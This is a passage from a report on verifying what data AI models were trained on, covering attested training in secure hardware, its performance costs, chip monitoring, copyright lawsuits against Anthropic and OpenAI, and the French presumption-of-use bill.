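5. When training ends, the program hashes the finished weights.
6. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number, and the hashes of the data, settings and weights.
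7. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the declared dataset and the model on sale.

If the program accepts no data from anywhere else, the report establishes that the training run used only the declared dataset. Methods that repeat a sample of the training steps will usually miss a dissertation used in only one step. With secure hardware, adding the dissertation would change the dataset's hash.

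The sealed area could also search Anthropic's training data for the drafts of Mestre, the biologist in the Claude transcript dispute. Once both had confirmed that the program would reveal only whether it found a match, Anthropic could load its data and Mestre could load his drafts. Unlike a comparison of hashes, this search could look for paraphrases and translations.

Early versions of attested training were modest. *Laminator* (2024) produced signed descriptions of small models and their data on an Intel processor. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) used a security chip found in most servers to link a model's weights to its code and data. Its prototype handled only fine-tuning on public data, and no third party had audited it.

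### What PAL\*M attests

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the approach to large language models, using an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Their system signs reports on several kinds of operation:

| Operation | What the signed report links together |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | The original dataset and the processed one |
| Measuring data | A dataset and a statistic, such as the distribution of word lengths |
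| Training | The dataset, settings, model design and finished weights |
| Fine-tuning | The starting weights, the added data and the new weights |
| Evaluation | The weights, the test set and the score |
| Answering a question | The weights, the question and the answer |

A checker can join these reports into a chain, because the output of one operation is the input of the next. For example, a regulator could follow a dataset through filtering and training to an answer from the finished chatbot. A developer that trained one model under supervision and sold another could not complete the chain.

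Large datasets don't fit in the sealed memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk that the owner controls. The system hashes each record as the program reads it for training. If the program hashed the whole dataset first and read it again during training, the owner could swap records in between.

Training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the sequence would be different every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the records' hashes instead. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 4. Multiply them, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

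3 × 5 × 4 = 60, which leaves 60

The order makes no difference. But if the owner replaces the third record with one whose hash is 9, the product is 135, which leaves a remainder of 38. If the program reads the first record twice, the product is 180, which leaves 83. The real system divides by a prime number 2,048 bits long. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the owner can't supply record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

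This hashing adds little to the cost of training but a lot to the cost of simple statistics:

| Task, with the data on disk | Without hashing and attestation | With them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) on a collection of books | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6 percent |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4 percent |
| Measuring the distribution of an attribute in the books | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74 percent |

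Chantasantitam and colleagues report the last increase as 42.5 percent because they divide the extra time by the longer total. When the dataset fits in the sealed memory, the program hashes it only once, and the increase for training and for statistics is about 0.02 percent or less.

Each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds to hash, whatever the task. Hashing a billion documents would therefore take one processor core about a month, or 100 cores about seven hours. Both columns of times come from a machine already in sealed mode, so they exclude the overhead of that mode. The tests used only one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work.

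### Proving a group's share of the data

An attested statistic is the closest thing to a proof that a dataset is representative. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) defined the developer's task as convincing a checker that a group makes up a required share of the training data, without revealing the data. They tried two methods, neither of which uses secure hardware.

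The method that needs less computation looks in the model for traces of a group's share of the training data. The checker trains 1,000 models on datasets with different shares of women, for example, and then trains a classifier to recognise the share from the first layer of a model's weights. In one test on census data, the checker set the classifier to accept no more than 5 percent of the models that should fail. It recognised every model trained on data with no women, but only 13 percent of those trained on data where women made up about half. The test did worst in the middle of the range, which is where a rule requiring balanced data would need it to work.

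The other method splits each value between two servers so that neither can read it. Suppose three records have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means a woman. The developer picks pairs of numbers whose sums end in the right digit:

| Record | Value | First server's number | Second server's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Last digit of the total | 2 | 9 | 3 |

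The two last digits add up to 12, which ends in 2, so the checker learns that the dataset contains two women. The servers then train the model on the same hidden values, which stops the developer from switching datasets after the count.

This method makes no mistakes if the servers follow the procedure and don't pool their numbers. But training even small networks this way took 18 to 35 minutes and generated 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic.

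PAL\*M counts the records inside the sealed area, and its report ties the result to the dataset's hash. A regulator could learn that 48 percent of the records behind a recruitment tool are labelled as women's without seeing any of the applications. People must still choose the population, the groups and the permitted gap. They must also check the labels, because the hardware will sign a count even if the labels are wrong. For text from the web, there may be nothing to count, since most pages don't record their authors' sex or ethnicity.

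### What sealed mode costs on current chips

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost of sealed mode itself. They ran the same work with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight B200 chips:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model, with well-configured software | About 1 to 3 percent |
| Running a model, with standard software | 30 to 40 percent in the worst cases |
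| Training a 41-billion-weight model | 13 percent |
| Training a model of about 43 billion weights that uses only part of its network for each token | 11 percent |
| Training the 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers | 24 percent |

Sealed mode slows training more than it slows running a well-configured model, because the chips constantly exchange results during training and sealed mode encrypts every exchange. The arithmetic inside each chip is about as fast as usual.

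An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much larger slowdowns. Training on four sealed GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending fewer, larger packets cut the slowdown to about three times. Newer hardware may explain much of the improvement since then. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't protect the direct links between GPUs, so sealed traffic must go through the host processor, while the Blackwell generation encrypts those links.

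If the slowdown of 10 to 13 percent held for a run that cost $100 million, protection would add roughly $10 million to $13 million. But Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation or traffic between machines, and a large run depends heavily on that traffic. Sealed mode currently blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data must pass through both machines' processors. A new standard for connecting devices to sealed areas could allow direct transfers, but the hardware and software they tested don't support it yet.

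### Recording first and recomputing later

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training large models entirely inside sealed areas is impractical. Training has to store the weights, the optimizer state and many temporary results, which together exceed the memory of one sealed area. Developers therefore spread the work over many machines, often with chips that have no sealed mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's A100, still a common chip, has none. When Jin and colleagues trained a small image model entirely inside a sealed processor, training took about 31 times as long as usual.

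The Blackwell results weaken the argument about memory, since a 41-billion-weight model trained in sealed mode on one machine, but they don't affect the argument about clusters and older chips.

Jin and colleagues' alternative, AFTUNE, lets the developer train on ordinary chips and uses the sealed area only for checking. It is designed for a client who pays a company to fine-tune a secret model on the client's data:

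1. The system divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps.
2. During training, the company saves the values that enter and leave each block, and sends the client their hashes.
3. After training, the client picks some blocks at random.
4. A sealed area on the company's processor recomputes those blocks and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

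The client never sees the weights and doesn't need any GPUs, whereas the replay methods in the previous section required a regulator to have access to the model and suitable hardware.

Recording added 11 to 28 percent to the training time of a 14-billion-weight model and 18 to 36 percent to that of an 8-billion-weight model. Larger blocks add less overhead but take longer to check. For the larger model, the company had to store at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a billion examples would need about 87 petabytes, so the method suits fine-tuning much better than pretraining.

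The layout of the blocks also makes false data easier to find. A company that swaps in other training examples has to feed them into the model's first layers, so the client can focus its checks on those layers' blocks. If the company replaced 10 percent of 2,048 examples, checking 10 percent of these input blocks would reveal the swap 97.8 percent of the time, while checking 20 percent of all blocks would reveal it only 35.9 percent of the time.

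A regulator could use the same method, but it would start out knowing less about the data than AFTUNE's client, who supplied it and knows what it should contain. The developer would have to commit to its dataset before training.

Ge and colleagues instead use a sealed processor to keep and update the weights, while ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations and the processor repeats a random selection of them. This took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than unverified training, whereas doing everything in the sealed processor took 8 to 9.2 times as long. The system certifies differential privacy, a limit on how much any single record can affect the model. That could help a data protection authority, though it doesn't identify the records. But the system is designed to catch repeated cheating. In tests, falsifying fewer than 50 steps gained a developer little, but a developer that wanted to add a single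 book would need to falsify far fewer.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The checker has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could certify a fake chip. An American regulator may accept having to trust Intel and NVIDIA, but a Chinese one may be less willing to. Better codebreaking may also make the signatures forgeable, as the section on cryptography explained.

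Attestation keys can also leak. Guo and colleagues describe a long series of attacks that extracted secrets from sealed areas by observing indirect signs of what the software was doing. A developer that obtained an attestation key this way could sign false reports about its training. Guo and colleagues therefore propose areas that protect only the integrity of the computation. The owner can read everything inside but can't alter it unnoticed, and the attestation key stays in separate hardware that no software can read.

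This suits training data well, since a developer doesn't need to hide its data from itself. In tests where several organisations trained a model together, a version for existing chips reduced speed by less than 12 percent. The full design would require the chip maker to change the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Even the strongest of these designs depends on nobody tampering with the hardware, and an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can often defeat its protections.

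Like the proofs and replays in earlier sections, an attested run doesn't show whether the developer obtained its data lawfully. If the run starts from an existing model, the attestation also doesn't cover the data used to train that model, unless an earlier report covers that training.

### Looking for runs that nobody declared

In an earlier example, a model trained on pirated textbooks wrote practice problems for a second model. If the developer attested only the second model's training run, every signature would be valid. To find the first run, a regulator would need to know what the developer's other chips had been running.

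*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check what a model was trained on. Governments would track specialised AI chips from the factory, so that no company could secretly build up a stock. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save the part of the model in its memory and record a hash. If a developer could predict the timing, it would swap in innocuous weights. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips for signs of tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explains the saved weights, which would reveal the training data.

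Inspectors can detect a larger training run by examining fewer chips, because the company has to use more of its chips for the run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and the regulator wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a run within a month of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips a year to detect a run the size of GPT-3's, but only 60 to detect one about 400 times larger. Shavit estimates that checking 10 million chips worldwide for very large runs would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

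The system would miss small runs, including most fine-tuning. It would also miss training on chips sold before the system began, if they lack the necessary security features. Firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Shavit, Choi and Duvenaud have since developed one part of the plan, checking transcripts, in the tests described in the previous section. No government appears to have adopted chip monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that attesting workloads on AI chips still "requires R&D" before governments could rely on it, and that the technology is better suited to checks on a single GPU than to a full frontier training run.

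### Whether anyone uses attested training today

No regulator or frontier developer appears to have announced that it uses attested training, and none of the laws described in earlier sections requires it. Companies have explored the easier task of running finished models in sealed areas, and Anthropic published research on this with Pattern Labs in 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service, but suggests that providers could meet a legal requirement for attested use of models within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

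## What can inspectors, courts and legal presumptions do where proof is missing?

Courts can make a developer open its datasets, hand over internal messages and answer questions under oath. In the United States, a lawsuit revealed how Anthropic had obtained millions of pirated books, which no test on a finished model could have shown. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and lawyers who search a company's data still depend on the company to show them all of it.

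Some European lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof onto developers through a presumption of use. If there were some sign that a developer had used a work, the developer would have to prove that it hadn't. The European Parliament has called for such a rule and the French Senate has passed one, but neither has become law.

### Searching OpenAI's datasets

In autumn 2024, OpenAI gave lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News two virtual machines (simulated computers) to search its training data for the newspapers' articles. According to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, the lawyers and their experts spent more than 150 hours searching in the first weeks of November.

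On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers' lawyers told the judge they had "no reason to believe" this was deliberate, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure, and that the publishers had to redo weeks of work.

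The problem arose because the company under investigation controlled the machines where the investigators kept their results. An inspector could avoid this by copying results to a separate computer each day. Recording a hash of the dataset before the search began would also let the inspector check later whether the data had changed.

OpenAI and the publishers still disagree about what the company could have searched for them. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff, reports the publishers' claim that deposition testimony shows OpenAI could have provided the data they had long sought. The public version of the testimony is mostly redacted, so outsiders can't judge the accusation. But it points to a general weakness of supervised inspection. Only the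 developer knows what search tools and copies of the data it has.

In March 2026 the court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output from before the company added a filter that blocks recitation of books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Outside testers have to get past such filters, whereas the logs show what the unfiltered model recited to ordinary users. They can't show which articles the model was trained on but never recited.

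The publishers' evidence has had problems too. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that the publishers withdrew a key study in autumn 2026 after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

### Pirated libraries in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, they obtained internal records and testimony about where the company got its books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies: about 200,000 from Books3, at least 5 million from the website LibGen and at least 2 million from another website, PiLiMi. It had also bought and scanned millions of printed books.

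Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to build a library from pirated copies (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026).

This made the source of each copy decisive. Anthropic's download records could show whether a copy of a novel was purchased or pirated, which no one could have learned by extracting the text from Claude.

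The authors also had an easier claim to prove than most people who complain about training data, because downloading and keeping the pirated copies was itself the wrong. They didn't have to show which files Anthropic had used to train which version of Claude. The case established much less about what the company had trained on than about what it had collected.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. The number of works is far below 7 million partly because many files were duplicates and the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that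 several appeals have followed. The settlement sets no precedent for other developers.

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers

A court can also rely on text extracted from a model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). In November 2025 the court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the court's observation that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%."

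The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and pay damages. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), OpenAI must also disclose how extensively it reproduced them and how much it earned from doing so. GEMA therefore won access to internal information with a simple outside test, but only about nine songs. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in December 2025.

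Famous lyrics are among the easiest texts to extract because they appear on many websites. The writer of an obscure novel probably couldn't have won this way.

Without evidence from inside the company, a copyright owner may have to drop its claim. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London, but dropped its claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. The High Court also held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts the Munich ruling with this decision, which came days earlier.

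### How a presumption of use works

The French bill, named after Senator Laure Darcos, applies only to civil cases. It would add one sentence to France's intellectual property code, which appears in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026). A case under it would go roughly as follows:

1. An author presents an indication, from a system's development, deployment or output, that makes it plausible that the provider used her work.
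2. The court presumes that the provider used it.
3. The provider can try to prove that it didn't.
4. If it fails, the court decides whether the use was lawful.

Even if use is presumed, the provider could still defeat the infringement claim, for example by relying on the EU's exception for text and data mining. *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an opinion from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, stresses that the bill presumes use, not infringement. It concludes that the bill is compatible with the constitution and EU law.

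A single indication could be enough. The Conseil d'État's list of possible indications includes a system's answers, technical reports, scientific articles, a provider's public statements and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. A French novelist might therefore rely on evidence from *Bartz* without having to obtain it herself.

This low threshold is the bill's main weakness. If courts accepted a membership inference test as an indication, its false positives would count as indications too. In the earlier example of 100,000 books, the developer could have to disprove false claims about 990 books it hadn't used. An amendment by Thevenot (2026), *Amendement N°AC15*, proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications instead of one. That would exclude many weak claims, but it would also exclude some authors who have only one piece of evidence.

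In a resolution of 10 March 2026, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a presumption that would instead apply against providers that haven't fully met the transparency duties the resolution describes. Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, adds that a provider that loses should pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*).

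Parliament's approach would reward disclosure, which the French bill doesn't do. *Amendement N°AC9*, proposed by the French deputy Bothorel (2026), would have exempted providers that comply with Article 53 of the AI Act, but it failed. The exemption would have had a serious drawback because the EU's public summary doesn't list individual works. A provider could have escaped the presumption without telling an author whether it had used her book.

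### Where the proposals stand

The resolution isn't binding, and the European Commission hasn't promised to propose a presumption. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission undertakes only to "investigate measures to strengthen the enforcement position of rightsholders."

The French Senate adopted its bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and a committee of the National Assembly approved it unchanged in June. Opposition then grew. Industry groups warned that some AI models might leave France, but did not name any (Boero, 2026, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*). On 18 November the committee backed a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The next day the far-right National Rally tabled a series of further changes. The Assembly then ran out of time to debate the bill (Journal du Net, 2026,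 *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

The bill therefore needs a new place on the Assembly's agenda. If the Senate's text became law, it would also apply to cases already before the courts.

### Can a developer prove that it didn't use a work?

Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that the bill demands the impossible, because nobody can prove that a particular work was not used in a model with billions of parameters. He also fears that any resemblance between a work and an output would trigger the presumption, since works of the same genre usually have something in common.

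Rudoni is right that the weights can't prove a negative. But a developer can search its training data instead, and offer evidence that the data is complete. How convincing this would be depends largely on what it recorded during training:

- **A new model with full records:** a court's expert could search the committed dataset and repeat parts of the run, which would probably expose a large hidden collection spread across the run, but not a single book.
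- **A small fine-tuning run:** the expert could repeat every step, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof or a report signed by secure hardware. Any of these could rule out undeclared data in that run.
- **An older model with incomplete records:** the developer can search whatever data it still has, but can't show that nothing is missing.

But a civil court doesn't require mathematical certainty. The Conseil d'État expects judges to weigh all the evidence and, if necessary, appoint an expert who protects trade secrets. Suppose a model reproduces two paragraphs of a novel. Its developer would have a reasonable defence if it produced detailed records, found no copy of the novel in them and traced the paragraphs to a published review, even though it couldn't exclude every other possibility.

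The objection is therefore weak for a large developer that keeps good records, but stronger for a small company that builds a product on someone else's model and has never seen the original data. The Conseil d'État points out that such a company could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability. This may not help much if the developer is abroad and refuses to cooperate.

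Rudoni also asks why France needs a presumption when an author can already request a court expert. The best answer is that an expert needs records to examine. A presumption shifts the disadvantage of missing records from the author to the developer, the only party that could have kept them.

A presumption still wouldn't verify the developer's answer, which could rest on an incomplete list, as under the proposed US TRAIN Act.

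### Insiders and missing records

Employees can also report that a developer's list is incomplete. Since August 2026, EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and they can report through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. California's SB 53 also protects some employees of frontier developers, but it concerns catastrophic risks, so it would rarely help someone reporting books missing from the list.

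Even a small chance that each person will speak up can add up. If ten employees know about a hidden dataset and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent

In practice, colleagues' choices aren't independent, because they share the same lawyers, loyalties and fears. A company can also reduce the number of people who know.

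A whistleblower's account is much more useful if investigators can check it against records. The AI Act requires providers to describe the type and origin of their training data and how they selected it in their technical documentation, but it doesn't require a full training transcript. Courts can order a company to preserve evidence, though usually only once a dispute has begun. OpenAI, for example, deleted two datasets of LibGen books in 2022, before authors sued it. The court in their case could order the company to hand over messages about the deletion, but these are much weaker evidence than the datasets would have been.

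Broad preservation orders can also harm people outside the dispute. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, and the general duty to keep them ended that autumn. A duty to keep training transcripts would be easier to justify, because it would cover what the developer chose to train on rather than every later conversation. Transcripts can also contain personal data, so the developer would still need to restrict access to them.

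### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected unlawfully from children, and paid a $1.5 million penalty. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models built from images of its customers.

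Deleting a model removes the benefit a company gained from unlawful data, which a fine might not do. Deletion is also practical when the company trained the model for one purpose on its own customers' data. The FTC knew where that data came from because the companies had collected it through their own services.

The FTC doesn't appear to have ordered the developer of a large general-purpose model to delete it. Destroying a model that cost $100 million to train would be harder to justify over the use of one dissertation, and millions of customers might depend on the model. US policy has also moved away from strict enforcement. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's aim of removing burdens on AI. That order didn't concern training data, but the decision makes new deletion orders less likely.

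Recent copyright cases have led to milder remedies. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*, but the settlement doesn't require it to destroy any models. In the GEMA case, the Munich court acknowledged that a developer can't easily remove data from a trained model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI could comply by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later versions. A filter would stop users from seeing the lyrics, but the lyrics would remain in the weights.

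Regulators would also need a way to verify deletion. A company could keep a hidden copy of the weights or, before deleting the old model, use it to generate training data for a new one.

### When lying costs less than a licence

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion wants to train on 20,000 books, and a licence costs €3,000 per book, or €60 million in total. The €3,000 is roughly the amount per work in *Bartz*, although that was compensation for piracy and a negotiated licence might cost more or less. The company could instead use the books without paying and omit them from the information it gives the Commission.

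The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €300 million. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the expected fine is

0.05 × €300 million = €15 million

A company that cared only about money would save €45 million on average by using the books and hiding that it had done so. The expected fine would equal the licence cost only if the chance of detection were 60/300, or 20 percent.

Better detection or a presumption could change the result. The table assumes that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine and that the original 5 percent chance of detection remains:

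| What changes | Expected cost of hiding the books |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 million |
| Ten employees know, each with a 2 percent chance of reporting | €67 million |
| A regulator repeats 50 of 1,000 training segments, and the books are spread over 50 | About €280 million |
| The same audit, but all the books are in one segment | €29 million |
| A presumption lets half of the authors recover the licence fee | €45 million |
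| A presumption lets half of the authors recover twice the licence fee | €75 million |

The audit results assume that repeating a false segment always exposes it. The 20,000 books contain 2.6 billion tokens, at about 130,000 tokens each. Each segment of a 10-trillion-token run holds 10 billion tokens, so the company could fit all the books into one segment and pay less on average than a licence would cost.

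A presumption that led only to ordinary licence fees wouldn't be enough. With the expected fine at €15 million, three-quarters of the authors would have to win before hiding the books cost as much as being honest about them. If courts awarded double the fee, that share would fall to 37.5 percent.

US copyright law creates a stronger deterrent because courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proof of the author's loss. For 20,000 registered books, the maximum is $3 billion. Even a 5 percent chance of paying that much is an expected cost of $150 million, more than twice the assumed price of the licence.
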